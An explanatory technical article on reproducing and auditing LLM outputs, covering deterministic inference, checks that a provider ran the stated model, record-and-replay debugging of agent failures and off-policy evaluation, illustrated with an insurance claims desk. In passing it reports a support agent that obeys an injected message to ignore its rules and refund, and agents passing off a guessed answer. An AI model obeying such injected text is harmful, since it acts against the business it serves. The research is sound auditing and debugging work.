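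That difference is harmless, but an early difference can grow more when a model reasons at length before answering. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that such differences can change reasoning models' chains of thought and accuracy, and that GPU count, GPU type and batch size all matter. A published accuracy figure should therefore come with the hardware and batch settings used to produce it.

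The lab rewrote the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the GPU, so that the order of addition didn't depend on the batch. For example, a batch-invariant kernel might always add up 1,000 items in three blocks of 256 and one of 232, however many cores are free. With these kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 55 seconds instead of 26, and a better version of one kernel cut this to 42.

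### What determinism costs now

SGLang and vLLM, two widely used open-source programs for serving language models, now offer deterministic modes. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang built on the lab's kernels. Determinism can still greatly reduce throughput, the amount of text a server produces per second. *CoRun* (2026) measured losses of up to 74%. In *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed determinism forced its whole batch onto the slower kernels and cut throughput by 56%.

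Both papers propose methods with less overhead. *CoRun* keeps most of the fast kernels and pads batches to a fixed size. *LLM-42* generates text at full speed, then checks it using a fixed order of addition and regenerates any part that doesn't match.

Xin and colleagues came closest to normal speed. They noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that outputs vary because the server chooses a kernel to suit the current batch. Their system fixes the few values that determine this choice, after tuning them for the expected traffic. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as a normal server, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the built-in deterministic modes. But the tuning has to suit the actual traffic. In the worst case they tested, settings tuned for short chats took more than four times as long on long documents as the right settings did. The outputs also match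 only when the hardware, software and settings are the same.

A server may also split a long prompt into chunks or reuse work saved from an earlier request, and its deterministic mode may not cover these steps. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) define an inference system as deterministic only if none of this affects the result. With the model and set-up fixed, two requests with the same prompt and the same random state must get bit-identical scores for every possible next token, at every step both runs reach. They tested four configurations of the deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang. Three of the four matched in every comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, but all four had mismatches with Gemma 3 4B in every category of test, including batch size.

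Qin and colleagues' engine produced matching outputs in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, but it was slower than SGLang's deterministic modes and runs on only one GPU. An insurer that needs identical bits should therefore test its own model and configuration. It should test accuracy separately because, as Qin and colleagues point out, an engine that answered every prompt with zeros would be perfectly deterministic.

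### Checking that a stated model produced an output

The model's name in a decision record doesn't prove which model ran. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a test in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave outputs statistically incompatible with the published weights. Providers have a motive to substitute a smaller or more heavily compressed model, since it costs less to run.

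If inference is reproducible to the bit, an outsider with the weights can rerun the logged request and compare. *EigenAI* (2026) settles disputes this way, by testing whether independent reruns are equal. Cankaya shows that ordinary serving software can support such a check without a deterministic mode, provided that it uses no racing additions and the operator records five things:

- the GPU model;
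- the exact weights;
- how the GPUs shared the work;
- the software versions;
- the batch size at every step.

The auditor can rerun a random sample of the decisions instead of all of them. If a fraction p of the records is false and the auditor checks k records at random, the chance of catching at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If one record in a thousand is false, checking 3,200 gives a 96% chance.

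Auditors often have different hardware from the provider, so they can't expect identical bits. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that allows for this. The provider shares the random seed it used. The auditor runs the prompt and the logged output through a trusted copy of the model to find which token that copy would have chosen at each position with the same random numbers. If the provider is honest, over 98% of the tokens match. For the rest, the auditor measures how far the logged token's score fell below that of the token the trusted copy chose, averages this over many tokens, and compares the average with a threshold set from runs known to be honest.

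In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, 300 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit compression of the weights almost perfectly. Smaller changes were harder to detect. With one model, the normal variation between GPU types hid a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. Another piece of software that an honest provider might use differed from the reference about as much as a known form of compression did, so the researchers left it out of their main baseline. Someone has to set a limit on acceptable variation, and a dishonest provider can then make any change that stays within that limit.

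Checks that allow small numerical differences can also miss faults. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) introduced five kinds of fault into the last stage of a GPU calculation and tested whether such checks caught them. Four of the five kinds passed every check, even when the fault corrupted every number in the output.

A tolerance-based check also provides weak evidence about a single decision. Karvonen and colleagues found that slightly misconfigured models often matched the correct one on over 95% of tokens, so a short refusal letter could easily be identical under both. Checking thousands of tokens from many claims can show that the provider generally ran the stated model, but not that it did so for a particular claimant.

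All these reruns need the model's weights, so for a closed model only the provider, or someone it trusts with the weights, can do them. Customers can instead compare distributions of answers. *One Token Is Enough* does this with trivial questions, such as a request for a random number, because models differ in which answers they give most often. This tests which model is behind a service, but it can't show whether that model produced a particular logged answer.

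### Reproducing the training

To reproduce a decision, the insurer needs the model's finished weights but doesn't need to know how they were produced. Reproducing the training means starting from the data and code and arriving at the same weights. An auditor might ask for this to confirm the insurer's statement that it trained its fraud model without claimants' postcodes, since rerunning old decisions couldn't confirm it.

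Training is harder to repeat than text generation. The calculations that adjust a model's weights more often use additions whose order can vary between runs, which are rare in text generation. Each small difference then carries over into the next adjustment. Cankaya notes that deterministic alternatives exist and that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used them for its V4 models.

Rounding can affect whether training works. In reinforcement learning, one program often generates answers while another learns from them, and rounding can make the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same text. Xin and colleagues trained a small model with a recipe known to be unstable. With standard software, its average reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436 over about 200 steps. When the two programs' probabilities matched bit for bit, training stayed stable and the reward reached 0.843.

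Some steps between training and use are easier to reproduce. Before running a model, people often quantize it, which means storing its weights with fewer bits. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) proposes that independent parties repeat this step and compare the hashes of the resulting files. This works only if honest rebuilds are identical. With llama.cpp, a popular quantization tool, one compiler setting made them identical on all the platforms tested, but it was still not the default in September 2026. Without that setting, a mismatch could result from tampering or from using a different computer.

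### Is it enough to record the outputs?

If the desk stores every output, it doesn't need determinism to establish what happened, provided that the decision record is complete. It can also rerun its own code on the stored model outputs without calling the model again. Mandl and colleagues likewise argue that tracing a decision doesn't require reproducing the model's internal steps.

A record of one refusal doesn't show how often the policy would refuse the same claim. Suppose a candidate policy wrongly refuses a £1,400 claim, and the desk reruns the claim 100 times without letting the decisions take effect. If 96 runs end in refusal, the policy has a consistent fault. If only four do, the claimant was unlucky, and other claimants probably will be too.

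The distinction also matters when someone tries to fix the fault. Suppose the true refusal rate is 4%. An engineer edits the prompt, reruns the claim once and sees a payment, but that had a 96% chance of happening even if the edit did nothing. The engineer would need to rerun the unedited policy 74 times to have a 95% chance of seeing even one refusal. If the desk can reproduce the original refusal exactly, the engineer can start from a run that is known to fail. Shah's tool reruns agents to find the step that caused a failure. Because a rerun agent may not take the recorded action, the tool reports how often it does.

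Shah also found that a model on a local machine, handling one request at a time with a fixed seed, gives exactly the same output each time. This is an easy way to get a stable system for debugging, but it may not reproduce the original refusal if the live server processed that request in a larger batch. A repeatable system can also hide a near tie, because it gives the same answer every time even when slightly different rounding would have reversed it. For a disputed claim, the desk should therefore also try several seeds and batch sizes.

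## What does replaying a failed run reveal about its cause?

Running a disputed claim 100 times shows how often the desk gets it wrong, but not which model reply or tool call led to the mistake. Record-and-replay lets an engineer hold the earlier steps fixed, change one thing, and see whether the outcome changes.

Replay comes from software debugging. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (2017) describes rr, a tool for Linux programs. It draws a boundary around the program, records everything that enters and every source of randomness or timing inside, then reruns the program with the recorded values. If the recording is complete, the second run goes through the same states as the first. For an agent, the boundary is usually at the calls to models and tools.

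SymTrace, the system that Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, built for teams of language-model agents, works in four steps:

1. During the original run, it saves every request to a model or tool, the result, and the request's position in the sequence. It also saves the task, the starting state and the settings.
2. To replay the run, it restarts the same program from the same state.
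3. Each time the program makes a request, it compares the position and content with the next saved entry. If they match, it returns the saved result without calling the model or tool. If they don't, the replay stops.
4. At a step the engineer has chosen, it applies the change, such as an extra instruction. From there on, live models and tools answer.

Stopping a replay at the first mismatch is inconvenient but important. If the system instead skipped ahead to a similar entry, the program would continue from a history that never happened.

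### One wrongly paid claim

Suppose the candidate policy at the claims desk paid £900 for a camera stolen from an unlocked car, although this year's terms exclude such thefts. The figures and the record are illustrative.

| Step | Recorded result | What the engineer does in the replay |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Language model reads the claim | Asks for the terms on theft from cars | Returns the recorded reply |
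| 2. Search tool looks up the terms | Last year's paragraph, which covers any theft from a car | Substitutes this year's paragraph |
| 3. History tool looks up the claimant | No earlier claims | Returns the recorded result |
| 4. Language model assesses the case | "Covered, low risk" | Runs it live |
| 5. The desk's code picks an action | Pay | Runs it live with the recorded random number |
| 6. Payment tool sends the money | £900 paid | Runs it on a test account |

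The engineer first replays all six steps unchanged. If somebody has edited the prompt since the decision, the request in step 1 won't match the recorded one and the replay will stop. The engineer then knows to fetch the right policy version before going further.

Next, the engineer substitutes this year's paragraph. Step 3 comes after the change, but its request for the claimant's history doesn't depend on the paragraph, so the recorded result is still correct. A live lookup might return a claim the claimant made last week. Jarmak recommends discarding only the results that depend on the changed step, and storing the new run as a separate branch to avoid overwriting the original.

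The hosted model's answers can vary, so the engineer runs the live steps twenty times with each paragraph. Say the desk pays in 19 of the 20 runs with last year's paragraph and in 2 of the 20 with this year's. The wrong paragraph then accounts for most of the error. The two payments made with this year's paragraph suggest a second fault, because the model sometimes recommends payment even when the exclusion is in its context. To find out why the search tool returned the old terms, the engineer would have to rerun the search on the stored version of the document collection.

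### When is the rebuilt history faithful?

Luan and colleagues list four conditions:

- The task, starting state, code and settings are the same as in the original run.
- Given the same state and the same result from a model or tool, the program always does the same thing next.
- The recording contains every model reply, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affects the program's state.
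- The replay checks each request before it returns a recorded result, and checks each rebuilt step against a hash of the original.

The model doesn't have to be deterministic, because the replay never calls it during the recorded part. But the recording has to cover the tools as well as the model. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) tested a system that returned recorded model replies but could not substitute recorded tool results. Its replays made no live model calls, yet only 2 of 10 workloads that used tools ran to completion. At the claims desk, a replay with the same omission could pay the claimant a second £900.

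Returning a recorded result doesn't recreate the original action's effect. If a replay returns "payment succeeded" and a later live step checks the bank account, that step will find no payment. The engineer has to restore the account to its earlier state, repeat the payment in a test copy, or choose a case in which the later steps don't need the payment. This can take a lot of work. *DoVer* (2025), which presents a debugging tool that tests suspected causes by intervening in a run, reports that adding checkpoints to existing agent systems required considerable engineering.

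### Matching outputs can hide different states

An engineer can check a replay by comparing it with the original run, but the result depends on what they compare. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed all 71 failed runs in an archive from AppWorld, a test environment with simulated phone, email, music and payment apps. The agents had acted by writing code, so Liu and Lu could rerun the archived code without calling a model. They used both the declared settings, which included a fixed random seed at the start, and the same settings with the random number generator also reset before every step. A replay passed only if it matched in two separate attempts.

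| What had to match the original | Runs that passed with declared settings | Runs that passed with the generator reset |
|---|---|---|
| Printed outputs, database changes and test verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and test verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Test verdict only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

Resetting the random number generator fixed the replay of 26 runs under the strictest check, but only four when printed text was ignored. Most of the gap came from login tokens, whose expiry times the app drew at random. The printed tokens differed, but the final databases and verdicts still matched in 24 of the 25 affected runs, and the other run timed out. The four remaining differences were in the phone app's database, which contained different rows, including different password-reset codes, although the outputs and verdicts were the same.

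Ignoring changes in the printed text is reasonable when replaying fixed code, but a live agent reads that text and may react to the change.

Even the strictest check missed some differences. Liu and Lu took one run that had passed this check under both methods, with matching database rows, and added the same call to each copy, asking the music app to send a password-reset code. Both copies returned the same success message but stored different codes, because their random number generators had reached different positions. When Liu and Lu set both generators to the same position before the call, the difference disappeared.

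Either reset code would have worked, so this difference was harmless, but another difference in the same run was not. With declared settings, the app had issued 20 different login tokens, while with the generator reset it had issued the same token every time. Liu and Lu added a short program that logged out and then tried to add a playlist using the first token. This worked in the copy with 20 tokens. In the other copy, logging out had cancelled the only token, so the app refused the request. An engineer testing a repair could have got opposite results from two replays that had both passed the check.

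Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, found the same problem in saved snapshots of a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. They restored each of 24 snapshots five times. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run for 9 snapshots when tools failed 5% of the time, and for 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. Once the snapshots included the random number generator's position, every copy matched the original. Comparing restored copies with one another would not have revealed the fault, and neither would comparing final grades, which were the same in every case.

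Computing each random number from the claim's event key avoids this problem, because the number then doesn't depend on how many the program has already drawn.

### Why a successful rerun proves little

An engineer who edits a prompt and reruns a failed task can mistake a chance success for a fix, and repeated attempts make this more likely. An agent that succeeds by chance on 10% of reruns has a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) of succeeding at least once in three tries.

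Luan and colleagues gave 200 web tasks to agent teams built with three popular frameworks, AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One. All the agents used the same hosted model at temperature zero. Of the 600 runs, 536 failed, and human annotators marked the step where each failure began.

Successful runs were also unstable. The researchers repeated each of 54 successful runs three times without changing anything. More than half of the repeats failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once. A team testing a harmless edit on these tasks could easily have blamed the edit for the failures.

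Replay brought back the original failure more reliably than a full rerun, but not every time:

| Measure | Full rerun | SymTrace replay |
|---|---|---|
| Same failure in a single attempt | 67.97% | 80.78% |
| Same failure in all three attempts | 41.42% | 52.43% |

SymTrace didn't reproduce the failure in 19% of single attempts, even though it rebuilt the history correctly, with every rebuilt step passing its hash check. It rebuilds only the steps before the failure and runs the failing step live, so the result can differ. In one case, Wikipedia had answered the original request but rejected the replayed one because it had received too many requests. A language model judged whether two failures were the same, and in an audit of 72 judgments, all five of its confirmed errors were reproductions it had missed. SymTrace's advantage over a rerun was about 10 percentage points when it had two or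 three steps to reuse, as in 71% of cases, and about 26 points when it had nine or more.

So the same history doesn't always lead to the same failure, which is why the engineer needs the twenty runs with the old paragraph as well as the twenty with the new one for the camera claim.

Luan and colleagues then compared ways to repair the failures. Three methods restarted the whole task and allowed up to three attempts. Restarting without advice repaired 6.90% of the failures, asking the agents to reflect on their failed answer repaired 4.29%, and giving them advice from a separate critic repaired 3.73%. The targeted method used a set of rules and a language-model judge to find a suspicious step, replayed the run up to that step and added an instruction suited to the problem. It repaired 20.15% of the failures with one attempt.

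Restarting partway through a run doesn't explain this result, because intervening at a random step, without evidence about what had gone wrong, repaired 3.73% of failures, and intervening at the last step repaired 1.31%. But the targeted method changed both the step and the instruction, so we can't tell from this experiment how much each contributed. It also left four in five failures unrepaired.

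Some of the accepted repairs didn't fix the original failure. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023, but the agents couldn't get the weather data from the web pages. With reflection or a critic, they reported that they couldn't determine the answer. In the plain rerun, they answered 30% but said they had relied on general weather patterns, and the evaluator accepted the answer.

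### Subtracting luck from a repair

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built a test that measures how much a proposed correction adds to luck. Their agents handle refunds, recalls and damaged stock for a simulated online shop. After an agent fails, another model reads the run and proposes one replacement action. The test rebuilds the run up to that step, checks that every earlier tool result is identical byte for byte, applies the replacement, and lets the original agent finish the task five times. It then does the same with the original action. The score for replacing action a with a′ at step t is:

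effect = success rate after a′ − success rate after a

The subtraction matters because replaying the original action at a random step, without any correction, led to success 27.7% of the time. Across 62 failures, Grok 4.7 scored highest of the 13 models. Its proposed corrections worked 55.8% of the time and had an effect of 51.3 points. No difference between models was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

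Diagnoses that differed by a single step could lead to opposite results. In one late-delivery case, the agent had paid several refunds and then sent the customer an incomplete email. Seven models replaced the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in all five runs, compared with one of five with the original email. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the refund at step 42, and the agent then succeeded in none of the five runs, compared with three with the original refund.

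An effective correction doesn't necessarily address the original cause, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. Passing the camera claim to a person at step 5 would probably prevent the wrong payment, but the search tool would still return last year's terms for other claims.

### Finding the step that decided the outcome

If an engineer doesn't have a correction in mind yet, Shah's Causal Agent Replay tool can search for the decisive step by resampling the agent's choices. It keeps the recorded actions before step k, lets the same agent choose again at step k, and runs forward many times to estimate how often the bad outcome still occurs.

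Shah's main example is a support agent that receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The call that issues the refund only carries out the earlier decision, even though it looks like the cause of the failure.

Redrawing an early step also redraws everything after it, so redrawing the order lookup would seem to prevent some refunds simply because the agent gets another chance to decide. Causal Agent Replay therefore picks the latest step at which redrawing still makes a statistically clear difference to the outcome. Here that step is the decision to refund, because the outcome is settled after it.

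This rule can't divide responsibility when a failure needs two mistakes. Suppose a claim is wrongly paid only if the search returns the wrong terms and the model also misses a warning in the claim. Let q be the probability that each mistake happens again when its step is redrawn. With both recorded mistakes held in place, the failure is certain. With one held, its probability is q, and with neither held, q². Shah uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each step's contribution over every order in which the steps could be fixed:

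share of each step = ½[(q − q²) + (1 − q)] = (1 − q²)/2

With q = 0.3, each step's share is 0.455, and together they account for the whole increase of 0.91. Shah tested the tool on a simulated case with this total and got shares of 0.44 and 0.45 for the two responsible steps and about 0 for an uninvolved step. These tests show that the method works on a small model with known causes built in. Shah didn't validate it on real agent failures, and tools with real side effects are outside its scope. The method also needs many runs, which can be expensive for a long task.

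Some failures have no decisive step. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) used replay to look for the first action after which the correct actions could no longer complete the task. They found one in only 66 of 596 failures of airline and retail support agents. In most of the others, the agent had stopped while success was still possible. A claims agent that never asks for a receipt fails in the same way.

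This also affects benchmarks that score a diagnosis against a labelled step. Naagarajan and Streif found that always naming the last step, without reading the run, matched 67% to 96% of the labels. Where replay could confirm a decisive step, the same method did little better than chance.

### Turning a failure into a regression test

Once the engineer has a fix, the recording can help keep the fault from returning. Chawla and Koul's recording tool, Chronicle, lets a developer run new code for chosen calls and use recorded results for the rest. In one of their six test incidents, a customer asked to sell about $1,000 of stock, but the trading tool sold 1,000 shares worth about $190,000. The test for this incident reuses the model's recorded request, runs the trading tool's new code live, and checks that the tool blocks the order.

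For all six incidents, these tests failed on the faulty code and passed on both the fixed code and harmless edits. Tests that returned recorded results for every call failed on all three versions, because they never ran the new code and always returned the recorded unsafe result.

Chawla and Koul then made 192 small changes to the fixed tools, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". The Chronicle tests caught 51 of them, while the fully recorded tests caught none. Of the 141 changes the Chronicle tests missed, 110 did not change the decision on the recorded input. The other 31 changed details that the tests were designed not to check, such as a status label. None of the missed changes let the recorded unsafe action through.

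Chawla and Koul wrote the faults, fixes and tests for these small simulated agents together, so the results don't show how many faults the method would catch in a real system. Each recording also tests only one input. A test built from the camera claim could catch a change that lets thefts from unlocked cars through again, but it wouldn't reveal that the desk mishandles bicycle claims. The insurer would need a recording for each kind of mistake it wants to catch.

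### What the recording doesn't contain

Replay can't supply information that nobody saved. If the camera claim had depended on an unrecorded phone call between the claimant and an employee, the engineer could rebuild every model and tool call and still not know why the claim was paid.

A changed action can also lead to a question that nobody asked in the original run. With this year's terms, the replay might produce a question about whether the claimant had locked the car. The engineer can try the replay with "yes" and with "no" and report both results, but can't tell from the recording which answer the claimant would have given.

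Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, measured how quickly a recording stops being useful after a change. The experiment rebuilt coding agents' runs up to a chosen step, then continued them with a different model. It reconstructed 707 of 708 histories exactly. But after an early switch, 74% to 77% of the runs took a different action at the next step, and on average only 3% to 8% of the recorded later states still applied. Some of this was ordinary variation, since runs that continued with the same model also diverged, though less.

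Gonuguntla also tested a shortcut that predicts the result of switching models from the new model's own recording of the same task. It missed all three successes that the switches produced and predicted two that didn't happen. Five cases are too few to estimate an error rate, and the small models in the test solved almost none of the tasks. But the errors arose because the new model's recording started from the beginning of the task, not from the files the first model had already changed, and that problem applies more widely.

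Likewise, a replay of the camera claim can show that the corrected desk would have refused it, but not whether the claimant would have accepted the refusal, complained, or sent proof that the car was locked.

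## Can old records show how a different policy would perform?

A replay of the camera claim can't show how the claimant would have responded to a refusal. The insurer has the same problem on a larger scale when it wants to know how the candidate would have handled a whole year of claims, because it needs to know both what the candidate would have done with each claim and what would have happened next.

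The stored contexts are enough to show what the candidate policy would have done. The desk runs it on 10,000 old claims without carrying out its choices. Suppose it pays 7,000 claims immediately, asks for receipts on 1,500, passes 1,200 to staff and refuses 300 (these figures, like all others for this desk, are illustrative). The insurer then knows how many claims its staff would have received and that handling the receipts would have cost £7,500, and employees can read all 300 refusals. This test costs little money and may be enough to reject a bad candidate.

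A different policy's outcomes are harder to work out, because each record holds only the outcome of the incumbent's action. To estimate the outcomes of other actions, the desk needs either the logged probabilities of the incumbent's choices or a model that predicts outcomes.

### Reweighting the records

The simplest estimate is the average outcome of the records in which the incumbent took the action the candidate would have taken. This estimate is wrong if the incumbent took that action more often for some claims than for others. Suppose the candidate always asks for a receipt, while the incumbent asked at random for 10% of phone claims and 50% of laptop claims. Among 100 claims of each kind, 10 phone records and 50 laptop records match the candidate. If valid receipts arrive for 40% of phone claims and 80% of laptop claims when requested, the matching records have a success rate of 44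 in 60, or 73%. If the desk had asked for receipts for all 200 claims, the rate would have been 60%. The estimate is too high because the incumbent asked for laptop receipts more often, so laptops are overrepresented in the matching records.

Inverse propensity scoring corrects this by dividing each outcome by the propensity, the probability with which the incumbent took its action. Each matching phone record then stands for ten phone claims, and each matching laptop record for two laptop claims:

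(4/0.1 + 40/0.5) / 200 = 0.6

Agarwal and colleagues use this formula for a candidate π and N records:

V(π) = (1/N) Σ 1{π(xᵢ) = aᵢ} · rᵢ / pᵢ

The term 1{π(xᵢ) = aᵢ} equals 1 if the candidate would have taken the logged action and 0 if not. To see why the formula works, suppose the candidate's action on one claim would lead to outcome r. If the incumbent takes that action, which it does with probability p, the record contributes r/p. Otherwise it contributes 0. The average contribution is therefore p × r/p = r, the outcome the desk wants to know. This doesn't require any theory of which claims succeed, but the propensities have to be right, and the logging errors described earlier can make them wrong. If the candidate also chooses at random, its own probability of taking the logged action replaces the 1 or 0.

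One set of records can be used to test many candidate policies, including ones nobody had thought of when the desk collected the data. In an A/B test, by contrast, each policy needs its own share of live cases. Agarwal and colleagues show that the error of the estimate grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies compared. At Complex, a news and video site, they started with a simple way of randomising, ran many experiments on the stored records, and found settings with higher estimated click rates without another live test.

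### Ten claims

The estimate can be very unstable when there are few matching records. For this exercise, suppose the incumbent asked for a receipt with probability 0.2 on every claim, and the candidate always asks. An outcome of 1 means that the desk settled the claim correctly, and 0 means that it didn't. Among ten claims, the incumbent asked for two receipts, with outcomes 1 and 0:

(1/0.2 + 0/0.2) / 10 = 5/10 = 0.5

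Now suppose that the incumbent had, by chance, asked for a receipt on a third of these ten claims, again with outcome 1:

(5 + 0 + 5) / 10 = 1.0

One more matching record raises the estimated share of claims settled correctly from half to all, even though one of the three matching claims was settled incorrectly. Two more successes would raise the estimate to 2.0, but a success rate cannot exceed 1.

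More records make the estimate more precise. If the incumbent asked for a receipt with probability p and the candidate's true success rate is q, each record's contribution has variance q/p − q². With q = 0.5 and p = 0.2, this is 2.25, compared with 0.25 if the desk ran the candidate and counted successes, so the desk needs nine times as many old records as live cases for the same precision. If the incumbent had asked for a receipt only 1% of the time, the desk would need 199 times as many.

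A common remedy is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. With three matches, this self-normalised estimate is 10/15, or 0.67. It can't exceed 1, but it is slightly biased in small samples.

How the incumbent randomises also affects the estimates. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) gives an example in which the incumbent chose uniformly among all actions. Because the candidate used only the ten best actions, estimates from small samples were often near zero or one. An organisation that plans to test new policies should therefore randomise mostly among actions that a sensible candidate might take.

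### When the incumbent never took the action

Old records can show how a candidate policy would perform only if the incumbent sometimes took each action the candidate would take, in the same kind of case. This condition is called support. The hand-written incumbent never asks for a receipt below £200, so the propensity for that action is zero, and no amount of data from its records can show what would happen if the candidate asked for one on a £120 phone.

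The formula doesn't detect missing support. Records that don't match contribute zero, including whole groups of claims that can never match. If the desk measures outcomes as losses in pounds, actions that the incumbent never took appear to cost nothing, and a candidate can look better the more of them it takes. Before calculating anything, the desk should separately list the claims that can never match.

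The insurer could also create support by adding some randomness to the incumbent. Asking for an unnecessary receipt costs £5 and takes a little of the claimant's time, so randomly choosing between requesting a receipt and paying immediately is probably acceptable for small claims. Refusing valid claims at random is not acceptable, so the insurer would do better to have employees investigate a sample of the claims that the candidate would refuse.

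### Combining the records with a prediction

The desk can also train a model m(x, a) to predict the outcome of each action and then average its predictions for the candidate's choices. This "direct method" gives steady estimates even where there are few matching records, but any systematic error in the model goes straight into the result. A doubly robust estimator starts with the predictions and uses the matching records to correct them:

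V(π) = (1/N) Σ [ m(xᵢ, π(xᵢ)) + 1{π(xᵢ) = aᵢ} · (rᵢ − m(xᵢ, aᵢ)) / pᵢ ]

Suppose the model predicts 0.6 for a receipt request on each of the ten claims. A success is then 0.4 better than predicted, and a failure is 0.6 worse. With two matches, one success and one failure, the estimate is 0.6 + (5 × 0.4 − 5 × 0.6)/10 = 0.5. A third, successful match raises it to 0.7.

| Estimate for the ten claims | Matching outcomes 1, 0 | Matching outcomes 1, 0, 1 |
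|---|---|---|
| Inverse propensity | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Self-normalised | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Doubly robust, with a prediction of 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The estimator is called doubly robust because it is right on average if either the propensities or the model's predictions are right. The corrections cancel the model's errors on average when the propensities are correct, and they average zero when the model is correct, whatever the weights. If both are wrong, the estimate may be wrong on average too. Where support is missing, there are no corrections, so the estimate there depends entirely on the model.

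### Watching alternatives while the policy runs

Inverse propensity scoring keeps a running sum, so the desk can update the estimate with every completed record. Agarwal and colleagues built this kind of updating into the Decision Service. While one policy makes the decisions, a dashboard shows the estimated performance of several others. An operator could set an alarm for when the current policy falls behind a simple alternative.

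They demonstrated it by feeding a day of MSN data through a running copy of the service. The service compared the learned policy with three rules that always showed the first, second or third article on the editors' list. Each estimate appeared about ten seconds after the reader's visit was complete. The learned policy overtook the rule that always showed the first article after 65,000 visits and finished the day 42% ahead of it. A site with 1,000 visits a second collects 65,000 records in about a minute. An insurance desk handling 200 claims a day would need almost a year, and would then have to wait for the fraud investigations. Such alarms therefore suit busy services with quick outcomes much better than they suit insurance.

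### Why the method fails for long sequences

An agent's record helps only if the incumbent took the candidate's action at every step, so the estimate has to divide by the product of all the propensities. If the incumbent had an 80% chance of agreeing with the candidate at each step, about one run in nine would still match after ten steps, and one in 70,000 after fifty. Errors in the propensities also multiply, so overstating each one by 2% makes the weight of a fifty-step run 2.7 times too small.

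For a language model, every token is a step. *OTROPE* (2026) points out that the probability of a long response becomes extremely small, which makes the ratios between two models' probabilities unstable, and that customers of a hosted model often can't see those probabilities.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, compared five language-model policies on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and treated GPT-5's grades as correct. Self-normalised reweighting picked the better of two policies only 38% of the time, which is worse than chance.

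Landesberg and Narayan had expected steadier weights to fix this. A standard check on the weights is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which estimates how many equally weighted records would be as informative. For example, 98 records with weight 1 and one with weight 100 are worth about four equally weighted records. Their adjustments to the weights raised the effective sample size from under 1% of the records to over 80%, but accuracy rose only to 47%. For the policies that really differed from the logged one, only 19% to 49% of the old responses resembled what the new policy would typically write, and adjusting the weights can't supply the missing responses.

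The successful method generated new responses from each policy and graded them with a cheaper model, whose scores were calibrated against a small set of GPT-5's grades. It picked the better policy 94% of the time. A doubly robust estimator that added the old records did no better. The accuracy figures measure agreement with GPT-5's grades, which may differ from what users want.

Reweighting could still work for the claims desk despite this failure, because the desk makes a single choice among four actions with known propensities. Landesberg and Narayan expect reweighting to remain usable for short outputs, choices among a few tools, and policies that are nearly the same.

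Another option for agents is to learn a model of the environment and run the candidate policy inside it, as *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) proposes. This avoids the unstable ratios, but errors in the simulated environment affect the estimate.

### Regenerating the last reply

OpenAI uses new responses on a much larger scale. In June 2026 it described Deployment Simulation, a method for forecasting how often a new model will misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give the steps:

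1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the candidate write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, then use fixed grading instructions to count how often each known kind occurs.
4. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations and compare the rates.

The last step is unusual and valuable because it tests the forecast against what the model later did. Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They compared the method with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a test set of conversations that had led earlier models to misbehave, and with the assumption that nothing would change.

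| Comparison | Deployment Simulation | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of change, where the real rate changed by at least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 (92%) | Challenging Prompts: 7 of 13 (54%) |
| Direction of change, all comparable cases | 20 of 27 (74%) | Challenging Prompts: 16 of 27 (59%) |
| More accurate forecast of GPT-5.4's rates | 6 of 9 categories | Challenging Prompts: 3 of 9 |
| More accurate forecast of GPT-5.4's rates | 11 of 20 categories | Assuming no change: 9 of 20 |

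The 92% covers only disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material, and pools three releases. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were ties on extremist content, with no failures found for either model. More importantly, nobody knows before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5, so a reader can't tell whether the 92% applies to a given forecast. The 74% is a better guide to how far to trust a predicted direction.

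Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that their GPT-5.4 forecasts would beat the assumption of no change. The results didn't support it (p = 0.66), partly because many rates hardly moved. The team had revised the forecasts after the model's release, but before any member had looked at the outcomes.

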